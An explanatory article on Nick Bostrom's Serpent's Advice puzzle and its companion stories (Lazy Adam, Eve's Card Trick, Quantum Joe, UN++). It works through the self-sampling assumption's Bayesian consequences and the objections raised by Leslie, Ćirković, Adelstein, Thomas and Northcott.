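# Serpent's Advice: Bostrom's Adam and Eve Puzzle for the Self-Sampling Assumption

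## What does the serpent tell Eve, and why does it follow?

Serpent's Advice is a thought experiment in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist as the particular observers they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised it to show an odd consequence of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. If it includes everyone who will ever live, then Eve, the first woman, can be almost certain that she will not become pregnant, whatever she and Adam do.

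Bostrom presented an early form of the material at a London conference on 6 November 1998. Bostrom (2000) told the story under the title "What the snake said to Eve" in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. The familiar wording comes from *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Bostrom (2002) reused it in chapter 9 of *Anthropic Bias*. From the thesis onwards, the serpent story is followed by two companion stories, Lazy Adam and Eve's Card Trick, in which the couple seem to acquire paranormal powers.

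In the story, Adam and Eve know that if they sleep together Eve may conceive, and that a child would mean expulsion from Eden and billions of descendants. A serpent tells them, "Go forth, indulge, and worry not about the consequences!" It argues that if Eve has a child, she and Adam will turn out to have been the first two people among billions, which was extremely unlikely. If she doesn't, they were certain to be the first two, because there will never be anybody else. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the risk of a child is therefore below one in a billion.

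Bostrom does not mean the story to be plausible, and he adds some stipulations, mostly in notes. The couple and any descendants they have are the only inhabitants of this world. God, if God put them there, does not count as an observer (nor, presumably, does the serpent). Adam and Eve know that they are the first two people and that nothing they do can change that. They are also extremely confident that one child would lead to a huge species. The probabilities in the story are credences, the degrees of belief a rational Eve should have.

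### Reasoning as a random sample

The serpent's argument relies on SSA, which Bostrom supports with independent reasons. One is a thought experiment called the Dungeon. The world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and everybody knows this. You find yourself in one of the cells and are asked what colour it is. Most people answer that it is blue with 90% probability. SSA implies the same answer, because under SSA your credence should match the fraction of observers in blue cells.

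Bostrom defends that answer with bets in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of the 2002 book. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, whereas if they toss coins, about fifty do. He concedes that this proves little by itself. A list that gave the right colour for each prisoner by name would win all hundred bets, and it fails as a guide only because nobody in the cells could tell it from the many wrong lists. The better argument is about odds. If every prisoner had a credence of 95%, each would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar to anyone in a blue cell, and together they would pay $95 and collect $90. At 85%, they would sell the same tickets for $85 and pay out $90. A credence of 90% is the only one at which no outsider can arrange bets that the group is certain to lose.

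How the prisoners came to be in their cells makes no difference. A lottery may have placed them, or they may have sat there since the beginning of the universe; as long as they have no clue to their own colour, the 90% stands. SSA is thus a rule about credences, and people who use it need not believe in any process that scatters observers at random through history. (Bostrom's image for the process he does without is a time-travelling stork.)

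Unlike the prisoners, Eve knows where she is, so the serpent's argument works only if SSA still applies to someone who knows her own position. A prisoner who steps outside and sees blue paint goes from 90% confident to certain, which can make it seem as if SSA no longer applies once you learn your position.

The Incubator, from the 2001 paper, is Bostrom's answer to this. The hundred cells now have numbers on the outside, from 1 to 100. A mindless machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops. On heads it also creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100. You wake up in a cell, knowing all this but not your number, and your credence in tails is 1/2. If the coin fell tails, you must be in cell 1. If it fell heads, the probability that you are in cell 1 is one in a hundred. Then you step out and read the number 1. Bayes's theorem gives

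P(tails | cell 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/100 × 1/2) = 100/101,

or about 99%. You have gone from ignorance about the coin to near certainty, and you did it by learning exactly which observer you are.

Bostrom compares this with an urn that holds either a single ball numbered 1 or a hundred balls numbered 1 to 100, depending on a coin toss. You draw a ball and it is number 1. You now know precisely which ball you have, yet it remains a random sample, and it is strong evidence that the urn held only one. Someone who was at 50% before reading the cell number and wants to stay at 50% afterwards also runs into trouble. Any other number would have proved heads. If some of the things you might read would push your credence in heads up to certainty, the one remaining possibility has to push it down, or the credences don't fit together. (The starting figure of 1/2 assumes that the self-indication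 assumption, on which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, is false.)

The Incubator still differs from Eden in that the person in cell 1 spends some time not knowing the cell number, whereas Eve has always known that she and Adam came first. Bostrom thinks this difference is irrelevant. On his account, SSA fixes conditional probabilities, of the form "I am an observer of such a kind, given that the world is like this", and these have the same values for someone who was never ignorant of their position. A correspondent, Matthew Donald, objected that one could not imagine Eve having to guess her birth rank. Bostrom replied in an October 2000 email, headed *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, by placing her on an isolated island, unsure whether there are other islands and whether anyone lives on them. This gives Eve the missing period of ignorance,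 but it doesn't quite show that an Eve who never had one must reason the same way. For that, Bostrom relies on the general reading of SSA.

### Eve's calculation

A person's birth rank is her position in the sequence of all observers who will ever have lived. Write R for Eve's birth rank and N for the total number of observers in her reference class. Bostrom uses the universal reference class here, the one that contains every intelligent observer who will ever have existed. He also supposes, to keep the counting simple, that all these observers live equally long and are alike in any other respect that might matter. SSA then gives

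P(R = r | N = n) = 1/n, for every r from 1 to n.

In a world of n people, in other words, each place in the sequence is equally likely to be yours.

Eve has two hypotheses to compare. Either she stays childless and N = 2, or she conceives and N is greater than 2 × 10⁹. On ordinary grounds Bostrom puts the chance of pregnancy at very roughly one half, so each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. Her evidence is that she is among the first two people, R ≤ 2. If there are only ever two people, this was certain:

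P(R ≤ 2 | N = 2) = 1.

If there are more than two billion, she and Adam hold two places out of more than two billion:

P(R ≤ 2 | N > 2 × 10⁹) < 10⁻⁹.

Putting these into Bayes's theorem,

P(N > 2 × 10⁹ | R ≤ 2) < (10⁻⁹ × 1/2) / (10⁻⁹ × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The two prior probabilities of one half cancel, so the answer is in effect the ratio of the two likelihoods. The serpent's conclusion follows from SSA and the stipulations.

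The web copy of the chapter, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, has "R = 2" where the thesis and the printed book have "R ≤ 2". Taken literally, "R = 2" makes the probability that Eve is second, given that there are two people, 1/2 instead of 1. But it also halves the probability that she is second among billions, so the ratio and the result don't change.

Donald also objected that Eve's birth rank is much less improbable than many other facts about her, such as the exact arrangement of the stars she sees. Bostrom agreed, but replied that improbability by itself is unremarkable, since any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The calculation depends on how probable the evidence is on one hypothesis compared with the other. The arrangement of the stars is equally probable whether or not Eve is about to conceive, so it isn't evidence either way,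 whereas under SSA her birth rank is a billion times more probable if she isn't.

The serpent assumes, without saying so, that if Eve does not conceive this time, there will never be more than two people. But a couple who have no child this year may well have one the next. Bostrom doesn't work out what happens if this premise is weaker, so let q be the probability that, if this embrace produces no child, no later one will either. The probability of Eve's evidence, given no conception now, then falls from 1 to about q, and her risk of conceiving now rises from 10⁻⁹ to roughly 10⁻⁹/q. If q is 0.01, so that a couple who fail this time would almost always have a child eventually, the risk is still only about one in ten million. The risk therefore stays far below what common sense suggests even if the premise is very doubtful. More strangely, the same arithmetic implies that Eve should now be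 nearly certain that she will never conceive on any later occasion.

The other premise, that a child would mean billions of people, is much more fragile. Bostrom notes that the couple must be extremely confident of it, and a calculation he leaves out shows why. Suppose they are only 99% sure, and that in the remaining 1% of cases the family dies out after ten people in all. In those cases, SSA gives Eve a 1/5 chance of being one of the first two people. The probability of her evidence given a child is then about 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and the risk of pregnancy is about one in five hundred. That is far below one half but two million times the serpent's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the family dies out. The serpent's advice is reassuring only because the story rules out such a catastrophe. Bostrom made the general point to Donald that whether Eve should expect to remain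 childless or expect a catastrophe depends on which she thought more probable before she took SSA into account.

Given these stipulations, the objectionable part of the result is how little Eve's medical knowledge affects it. Bostrom allows her a huge pool of fertility statistics, perhaps gathered from a population of lobotomized human drones. The drones are not observers, so they fall outside her reference class and do not change her birth rank. She may also know everything there is to know about the human reproductive system. Suppose all this raises the chance of conception from 50% to 99%, making the prior odds 99 to 1 in favour of a child. After the serpent's reasoning, the chance of pregnancy is still only about one in ten million. For it to be even, Eve's evidence would have to favour pregnancy by about a billion to one beforehand. Bostrom says that it seems foolish of her to act as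 if pregnancy were so unlikely, and he calls the result strange, but he insists that it follows from SSA.

### The same reasoning about our own future

The serpent's reasoning has the same form as the better-known Doomsday argument, which concludes that our early birth rank is evidence that there will not be vastly more humans after us. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) credits the argument to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and its development to Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses, that there will have been 200 billion humans in total or that there will have been 200 trillion. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, and under SSA that rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. If you initially gave the smaller total a 5% probability,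 Bayes's theorem raises it to 98%.

SSA's revision is harder to accept in Eve's case than in the extinction case. Her starting figure is an ordinary probability, which she can check against as many past cases as she likes, and SSA still overrides it. The 5% figure in the extinction case was a guess, since nobody has good statistics on the extinction of intelligent species, so a large revision to it is not obviously a problem.

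*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a recent paper that discusses Serpent's Advice alongside the Doomsday argument, identifies what seems wrong. Eve's credence in an event differs from the event's known probability only because the possible outcomes would lead to different numbers of people later on. The paper gives a simpler example. A nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, which picks a number from 1 to 50, picks 47. Not much else threatens a long and populous future. Someone who reasons as Eve does should expect 47. If the future would otherwise bring the total number of people to a thousand times what it is now, their credence in 47 should be about 95%, even though its chance is one in fifty.

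## Do Lazy Adam and Eve's Card Trick give the couple paranormal powers?

In the serpent's story, Eve can apparently foresee the outcome of an ordinary biological event. In the two companion stories, the couple pick an event that has nothing to do with them, make a birth depend on it, and then have reason to expect the outcome they want. They seem to control the event as well as foresee it. Bostrom thinks this appearance is misleading and spends most of his analysis explaining why.

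In Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child, perhaps an advanced form of in vitro fertilization. Having a child would have the same consequences as before. Adam is tired of getting up to hunt, so he and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam can now stay at home, almost certain that the deer will come.

Bostrom suggests a prior probability of one in ten thousand for a deer that morning and leaves the calculation to the reader. Suppose that a child would bring the total number of people to two billion. The couple's evidence is again that they are among the first two people (R ≤ 2), and the calculation goes as it did for Eve:

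P(no deer | R ≤ 2) = (0.9999 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.0001 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which makes the deer about 99.999% likely. The ordinary odds against it were ten thousand to one, but the couple's birth rank favours it by a billion to one.

The result depends heavily on how firm the couple's intention is. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that, if no deer came, they would lose their nerve and never have a child. Backing out would also leave them the only two people, and beforehand it is about a hundred times as probable as the deer coming. Adam should therefore give the deer only about a 1% chance and expect that he and Eve will back out. For the deer to have an even chance, the risk of their backing out must be no more than about one in ten thousand.

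Eve's Card Trick concerns something that has already happened. Adam shuffles a pack of cards one morning. Later Eve, who has had no contact with the cards, decides that the queen of spades shall have been on top, and the couple form the firm intention to have a child unless it is. With the same two billion people,

P(not the queen | R ≤ 2) = (51/52 × 10⁻⁹) / (51/52 × 10⁻⁹ + 1/52 × 1) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸.

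The chance that some other card is on top falls from 98% to about five in a hundred million.

Bostrom describes the serpent's story as apparent precognition. Lazy Adam adds apparent psychokinesis, or moving things by thought alone, because Adam chose the deer and should expect one only on mornings when he forms the intention. The Card Trick adds apparent backward causation, because Eve makes her decision after the shuffle.

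*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) goes further with a variant in which the couple know pi to two decimal places and have found a way to calculate it to five. They intend to have a child unless the fifth decimal is 7. If they start by giving each digit a one-in-ten chance, then under SSA the chance that it is not 7 is only about nine in a billion. In fact the digit is 9, and it could not have been 7 however history had gone. Even if they calculated the digit and got 9, they should conclude that they had made a mistake, unless their method goes wrong less than about once in a hundred million times.

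### More than one morning

A single deer could be luck. Adam is tempted to think he has magical powers because he can apparently repeat the trick, with a deer appearing every morning he forms the intention and on no other morning. Bostrom points out in a note that repeating the trick requires a larger number of descendants. He puts the number at "at least on the order of ten million" for two mornings and about 10⁴⁰ for ten.

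He shows no working, and the figure for two mornings is too low. Two independent deer have a prior probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If a failure on either morning leads to a total of N people, the couple's birth rank favours success by N/2 to 1. Even odds therefore require

N/2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1, or N ≈ 2 × 10⁸,

which is two hundred million people. With ten million, the chance of both deer would be only about 5%. The same calculation for ten mornings gives 2 × 10⁴⁰, close to the printed figure, so "ten million" is probably a slip. Nothing in Bostrom's argument depends on it.

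If the population at stake stays at two billion, longer plans soon stop working:

| Mornings in the plan | Chance of a deer every morning | Chance of a deer on the first morning | People needed for even odds of a deer every morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 99.999% | 20 thousand |
| 2 | 91% | 91% | 200 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 20 thousand trillion |

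The first deer becomes less likely along with the rest, because its arrival alone no longer keeps the population at two. Under a three-morning plan, deer must also come on the second and third mornings, or there will be two billion people. Adam's early birth rank therefore gives him little reason to expect even the first deer. With four mornings, the chance of a deer on the first is back to the ordinary one in ten thousand.

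An Adam who plans only one day at a time is better off. Each morning he can be 99.999% confident of getting a deer, provided he thinks he won't try again, because any earlier deer are already known facts. His confidence about this morning's deer should therefore depend on what he intends to do tomorrow, which is odd. It also means that under SSA he can't count on a deer whenever he wants one. To stay confident through a long series of attempts, he needs either an enormous number of potential descendants or to keep forgetting that he plans to try again.

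### Would the deer have come?

Bostrom begins his defence by granting, for the sake of argument, that Adam would have paranormal powers if a long series of coincidences did occur. But he claims that SSA gives us no reason to think that such a series would have occurred.

The calculation shows only that Adam has reason to expect a deer, and a rational expectation can be wrong. Bostrom imagines an intelligent observer who is outside the reference class and knows everything Adam knows except indexical facts such as "I am Adam" or "I am among the first two humans". She has no birth rank to reason from, so she gives the deer one chance in ten thousand, whether or not Adam has formed his intention. She and Adam both reason well from what they know, but they make opposite predictions. In some possible worlds the deer appears after Adam forms his intention, and in others it doesn't. The story doesn't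 specify which kind Adam lives in.

Bostrom needs a theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. He uses a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory. Of the possible worlds in which Adam forms the intention, you take the one most like the actual world and see what happens there. You compare the worlds only by their laws of nature and their history up to the moment of the intention.

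Suppose, then, that Adam and Eve existed and that no deer was near the cave. For a deer to have come anyway, the local deer would have to have been in different places beforehand. A long series of such arrivals would also require laws under which intentions can summon animals, and as far as anyone knows the actual laws are not like that. The closest world in which Adam forms the intention is therefore one without the coincidence, so if he had formed it, no deer would have come. Bostrom puts more weight on the laws than on the history. For a single morning, however, only the difference in history makes the world with the coincidence more distant, because one deer arriving by luck is consistent with the actual laws.

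This seems to leave Adam with a paradox. He believes that if he forms the intention, he will see a deer, and that if he doesn't, forming it would not have brought one. Bostrom replies that Adam's choice only gives him information about the deer, just as a falling barometer indicates rain but doesn't cause it. The choice can seem to affect the deer because what Adam should expect depends on what he chooses.

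The barometer comparison shows that evidence need not be a cause, but it is imperfect. Falling air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the rain, whereas Adam's intention and the deer's arrival have no common cause. They are connected only in Adam's credences, because of his birth rank. The comparison also casts doubt on the scheme as a way to hunt. If people should choose acts for what those acts cause, Adam has no more reason to form the intention in the hope of a deer than to push up a barometer's needle in the hope of a dry afternoon.

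One difficulty remains, which is that Adam could follow all of this himself. Writing I for the intention and D for the deer, Bostrom sets Adam's credence beside ours:

P_Adam(D | I) ≈ 1, but P_we(not D | I) ≈ 1.

These don't contradict each other, since they belong to people with different information. But we know everything Adam knew and more, and it is normally irrational to stick to your own opinion when you know that someone better informed disagrees. Bostrom answers that Adam does not know that we will exist. To Adam, we are hypothetical people with hypothetical credences, and he has no reason to adopt ours over any of the infinitely many other possible sets.

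If Adam learned that we exist, his credence in the deer would have to drop to zero, because we exist only if he had a child, and once he had formed the intention he would have a child only if no deer came. For the same reason, our own confidence that the scheme failed is weak evidence about how well such schemes work. Only a failed scheme leaves descendants to look back on it, so they will know that it failed however often such schemes succeed. The outsider's estimate of one in ten thousand is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on anybody having been born afterwards.

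### The cards were already in order

Bostrom says that the other two stories can be analysed along similar lines and doesn't go through them. For the Card Trick, the argument about counterfactuals is simpler. Eve has reason to expect the queen of spades, while an outsider would give it one chance in 52. Under Lewis's rule, the closest world has to match the actual one up to the moment when Eve forms her intention, and by then Adam has finished shuffling. So if the top card was the four of clubs, it would still have been the four of clubs had she formed the intention, and if it was the queen, she would have been right by luck.

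The rest carries over directly. For Eve, her intention is evidence about which card is on top, though it did not cause that card to be there. She can't adopt our credence because she doesn't know that anyone will exist later to hold it. If she did know, she could infer, once she had formed the intention, that the top card was not the queen.

Some defenders of SSA are less worried about backward causation. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, argues that there is no reason to rule it out in advance so long as it avoids the "bilking" paradox. This paradox arises when a later event is supposed to cause an earlier one, but the earlier event leads to something that prevents the later one. The usual example is a time traveller who kills an ancestor and so is never born to make the journey. Ćirković thinks the conclusions people draw from SSA avoid the paradox,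 because they do not remove anything that future observers need in order to exist.

That may be right about the Doomsday argument, but Eve could easily try something similar with her cards. She could look at the top card, see the four of clubs, and only then form the intention to have a child unless the card is the queen. The card would stay as it was, and the intention would now commit her to having a child. So her intention is a sign of the queen only as long as she hasn't looked. This is easy to understand if the connection is in her credences, as on Bostrom's account, but harder if her intention determines the card.

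### Misled, or wrong to expect it?

If all this is right, SSA leads Adam and Eve to expect things that almost certainly would not have happened. Bostrom denies that this is a reason to reject SSA. Any probabilistic rule misleads some of the people who use it, particularly those in unusual circumstances, and the first two humans are in extremely unusual circumstances. He compares them with the ten Dungeon prisoners in red cells, whose lost bets don't count against the rule they used. Bostrom admits that the comparison is incomplete, because Adam and Eve know much more than the prisoners do and the number of observers in their case is itself in question. He thinks it is presumably no easier to determine the overall effect of everyone using SSA here than in the Doomsday argument.

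The comparison looks worse when we consider how often people in Adam's position would be right. Imagine ten thousand separate worlds, each with an Adam who tries the scheme once. On the outsider's odds, a deer comes in about one of them, and the other 9,999 Adams are wrong despite being 99.999% confident. In the Dungeon, the prisoners were 90% confident, and 90% of them were right. (The worlds must be separate. If all ten thousand Edens were in one universe and the Adams knew it, SSA would have each Adam count the people in every Eden, and his credence would fall back to about one in ten thousand.) A defender can reply that the billions of descendants also belong to the reference class and that the rule should be judged by how it serves everybody. But the descendants already know that no deer came, so they have no use for advice about it.

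Matthew Adelstein objects to the reply itself in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese* in 2024. He agrees that a theory of probability may sometimes mislead people, but he is concerned with what Adam ought to believe, whether or not the deer turns up. Suppose a theory implied that anyone who feels lucky should be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. We would reject it even if the coin landed heads, because feeling lucky is no reason for such confidence. Adelstein thinks it equally obvious that Adam should not be confident that a deer will turn up.

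Ćirković offers a possible answer in his response to the physicist Ken Olum, who had appealed to the intuition that the chance of an event should not depend on its consequences. Ćirković says that this confuses physical probability with subjective probability, which comes from our ignorance. Adam's intention can change what he should believe about a deer arriving without changing the physical probability that one will. Adelstein replies that the intuition was already about belief. We can be confident that Alexander the Great existed, however improbable that was beforehand, because his existence explains evidence we already have. A deer that has yet to arrive explains nothing that Adam has observed, so its consequences should not affect his credence in it. In Eve's trick, the top card is already settled, but it doesn't explain anything she has observed either, because she would have been one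 of the first two people whichever card was on top.

A defender of SSA will say that Adam's birth rank is evidence even though the deer doesn't explain it, since having that rank is more probable if there are only ever two people. Adelstein's example of the lucky feeling doesn't refute this, because SSA supports its advice with a calculation and the lucky feeling has none. But Bostrom's remark about exceptional users doesn't answer Adelstein either. It explains how a good rule can mislead some of its users, but the dispute is over whether a rule that gives Adam this advice is a good one. Bostrom still calls the advice "deeply counterintuitive" at the end of his analysis.

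His defence does answer the charge of paranormal powers, since someone who accepts SSA can consistently hold that intentions don't attract deer or rearrange cards, and that the couple's schemes would almost certainly have failed. But it relies on the assumption that Adam is rational to be 99.999% confident of a deer, which was the strange part of the serpent's advice. The variant with pi is still strange even though causation isn't in question. Nobody would suspect the couple of changing a digit of pi, but SSA still implies that they should be nearly certain it is a 7.

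## Can a defender of the self-sampling assumption live with Eve's conclusion?

Bostrom does not claim that the three stories refute SSA. He writes that anyone comfortable with the implications may keep using it with the universal reference class, and that he has no further argument against doing so. He finds the implications repugnant enough to look for another theory. Some defenders have tried to make them easier to accept, and one of them thinks Eve need not believe the serpent at all.

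### Does the future have to be settled?

John Leslie, who developed the Doomsday argument, thinks that Eve should not regard the risk of pregnancy as negligible. Bostrom reports from personal communication that Leslie's reason is indeterminism, the view that the world's present state does not fix everything that will happen. Leslie holds that reasoning from SSA works without difficulty only if the relevant parts of the future are already "as good as determined". This has some appeal in the urn case, where it is odd to treat the ball in your hand as a sample from the final contents if nobody has yet tossed the coin that decides whether another ninety-nine balls go in.

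Leslie remains committed to some shift in probability even under indeterminism, as Northcott notes in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*. That weaker shift may still make Eve's pregnancy very unlikely. Her birth rank favours childlessness by a billion to one, and if indeterminism cut that to a thousand to one, her risk of pregnancy would still be only one in a thousand. Indeterminism would have to cancel nearly all of the effect to bring her risk back to anything like 50%.

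Bostrom has two answers. The first is that determinism is irrelevant to whether SSA applies. He doesn't argue for this, but Ćirković offers an argument that would support it, based on the B-theory of time, on which past, present and future are equally real. If that theory is right, future people belong in the count as much as past ones do, and there can be a fact about how many there will be even if nothing in the present guarantees it. Bostrom's second answer is that we can suppose Eve knows her world is deterministic. Leslie's exemption then no longer applies, and the serpent's advice sounds no more sensible than before.

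Bostrom doesn't apply Leslie's reply to Eve's Card Trick, but it seems to fail there even without special assumptions about physics. Once Eve forms her intention, the card already on top decides whether there will be two people or billions. The population size is therefore as good as determined, although neither she nor Adam knows it. By Leslie's own condition, the reasoning should then work, and it makes Eve almost certain that the top card is the queen. Leslie might answer that human intentions are never that firm, but even with a 1% chance that the couple would back out and stay childless, SSA raises the probability of the queen from 1 in 52 to about 66%.

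Leslie's reply can help only where the outcome is still a matter of chance. Even in the original story, whether an embrace leads to a child may depend mostly on whether Eve is fertile that night, which may already be determined. The variant in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* is harder still for Leslie, because it depends on a digit of pi, which was never a matter of chance.

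### A device with known odds

Bostrom's story of Quantum Joe is about an outcome of that kind. Joe, who does science as a hobby, knows that there has never been another observer. He makes a quantum device that outputs one digit, with a one-in-ten chance for each, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. A zero destroys the machine, and Joe has no materials left for reproducing in any other way. Under SSA, his being the first observer gives

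P(zero | R = 1) = (1/10 × 1) / (1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/10,001) ≈ 0.999.

Joe should be 99.9% confident of a zero, though he knows that its objective chance, its physical probability, is 10%.

This seems to break a rule that David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that the objective chance of an event is 10%, your credence in it should also be 10%, unless you have "inadmissible" information. The obvious example is the result itself, since someone who has seen a fair coin land tails should no longer give heads a credence of one half.

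Bostrom argues that Joe's birth rank is inadmissible too. On Lewis's account, chances summarize patterns of facts about the world. They are meant to be objective, so they leave out indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are. Such information usually makes no difference, but according to SSA it does in Joe's case. Joe can therefore accept quantum physics and the Principal Principle and still expect a zero.

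Lewis himself came to a similar verdict in 2001 about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Lewis was a "halfer", who thinks her credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3, because heads guaranteed that it would be Monday, while tails left Tuesday possible too. This holds even if the researchers don't toss the coin until Monday night. Lewis accepted that Beauty should then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, on the grounds that she has inadmissible evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Joe's reasoning has the same structure, with people in place of wakings.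 Dieks (2007) makes the connection explicit, arguing that halfers should agree that doom is imminent, and that the halfer position is wrong.

Lewis is a respected ally for Bostrom, but his agreement isn't much of an argument. Everyone accepts that seeing a coin is evidence about how it landed. Joe, however, would have been the first observer whichever digit came up, so his birth rank is evidence about the digit only if something like SSA is true. Calling his birth rank inadmissible shows that SSA is consistent with the Principal Principle, but it gives nobody who doubts SSA a reason to accept Joe's confidence.

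Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, offers a version of the Principal Principle that does not exempt Joe. Almost everyone who reasons about a coin toss knows who and when they are, so a rule that held only for people without that knowledge would apply only in bizarre cases. Thomas therefore makes the principle apply directly when your evidence is compatible with at most one position (a particular person at a particular time) in each possible world. Joe's evidence meets this condition, so his credence in a zero should be one in ten. The same principle supports the rival "thirder" answer to Sleeping Beauty, on which her credence in heads is 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

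Bostrom could say that Joe is an exception because the digit determines how many observers there will be. But critics find exactly that strange, so the exception needs independent support. The Dungeon and the Incubator give it little, because the people in them don't know at first which cell they are in. Joe has always known his position, and letting known chances guide belief is better established than SSA is for people like him, so Thomas seems to have the better case.

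The conflict also extends beyond quantum devices. Thomas treats an ordinary coin toss as having a chance of one half even in a deterministic world, if we describe the set-up in everyday terms rather than atom by atom. Eve's fertility statistics might give her a chance of pregnancy in the same sense.

Northcott raises the problem with a more realistic case, in which astronomers give one asteroid a 50% probability of hitting the Earth, where it would kill everyone, and another a 50% probability of hitting Mars. Doomsday reasoning changes our credence about the Earth but not about Mars, though the physical evidence is the same. Northcott thinks it should make us less worried about the Earth, but on Bostrom's arithmetic it should make us more worried. If about 60 billion people would ever live after a hit and 600 billion after a miss, SSA raises the probability of a hit to about 91%.

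Northcott also describes a quantum event with two equally probable results, one of them fatal to us, and says that a Doomsday reasoner who departs from 50% must "believe in miracles". That is too strong, since either result is consistent with the laws of physics. Northcott's main point, that the astronomers' figure should settle the matter, is fairer. A defender of SSA will reply that the calculation already includes this figure as the prior probability, and that birth rank is further evidence. Bostrom and Thomas disagree about whether birth rank is evidence for someone who knows the chance.

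### Would anyone ever be in Eve's position?

Another defence is to accept all these conditional verdicts but deny that anyone is likely to be in a situation where they apply. It starts from a story that, unlike the others, might come true. Bostrom imagines that in 2100 an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening, may damage human settlements. UN++ resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by some factor m.

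Bostrom gives no figures, so take m to be 1,000 and suppose each burst multiplies the total by m. Under SSA, the probability that a single burst on the list fails to happen rises from 10% to about 99%. With ten bursts on the list, the probability that none happens rises from one in ten billion to about 91%.

People could found such a government without magic, so a critic might say that SSA already gives us power over distant stars. As he did for Adam, Bostrom answers that carrying out the plan would indicate that the bursts won't happen but wouldn't prevent them. If nobody ever founds UN++, the bursts would almost certainly have happened even if somebody had founded it.

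He adds that on SSA we should think it astronomically unlikely that UN++ will ever carry out its plan. If it did, either a long series of coincidences would follow or we would be among the very first of an enormous number of people, and both are improbable on SSA. With the ten-burst list, our birth rank counts against the plan by about nine billion to one.

Ćirković suggests something similar in a note: if SSA is valid, it may imply a kind of "doomsday" that prevents anyone from creating UN++. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein reports a fuller version from a 2004 paper by Ćirković. Just as time travellers can be sure that they won't prevent their own births, Adam and Eve should expect not to get into situations that SSA makes improbable. They may not embrace, or Adam's scheme may break down so that they have few descendants even if no deer appears.

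How far this helps depends on the numbers. Suppose that Eve is initially 50% likely to embrace Adam, that an embrace has a 50% chance of leading to a child, and that she stays childless if she refrains. Beforehand, the probabilities are 1/4 for an embrace with a child, 1/4 for an embrace without one and 1/2 for no embrace. Her birth rank nearly rules out the embrace with a child. The other two keep their proportions, so the probability that she embraces Adam falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is hardly "almost never". If Adam is initially 50% likely to form his intention, and would otherwise stay childless, the probability that he forms it does fall to about one in ten thousand, but only because the deer is so improbable.

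The effect can also go the other way. Suppose that Adam and Eve would certainly have a child without the scheme. Forming the intention is then their only chance of remaining the only two people, and under SSA Adam should be 99.999% confident that he will form it. A defender who hopes such schemes never get started would have to explain why this couple should expect to start one.

Adelstein has four replies of his own. First, in his example of a nuclear device that destroys the world if a random number generator picks 47, the situation can arise without anything unlikely happening, and SSA still favours 47. Second, he thinks somebody could conceivably know their situation well enough for the stories to work, perhaps because their physics was very simple or because they had received a powerful revelation. Such a person might be justified but mistaken, and should still not expect the improbable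 outcome. Third, he says it doesn't matter if nobody could rationally hold the beliefs in the story, since we can say that anyone certain of a claim should bet on it at even odds, even if nobody could rationally be certain of it. Finally, he finds it very strange that Eve should expect not to have sex merely because it would lead to many descendants.

The last of these seems the most damaging, because it applies even where Ćirković's argument works. In moving from 1/2 to 1/3, Eve already judges a present event by how many people would exist later. The move also leaves the serpent's advice intact, because her risk of conceiving, given that she embraces Adam, is still about one in a billion.

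Bostrom also considers whether Adam could ever be sure enough that a message from God was authentic, or that he wasn't dreaming, and whether UN++ could rule out aliens in some remote corner of the universe. Ćirković suggested to him that such doubts might make the stories somewhat less troubling. Bostrom suspects that realistic figures for these uncertainties would only make the weirdness smaller and harder to notice. He adds that the people involved could spend years checking their situation by several independent methods.

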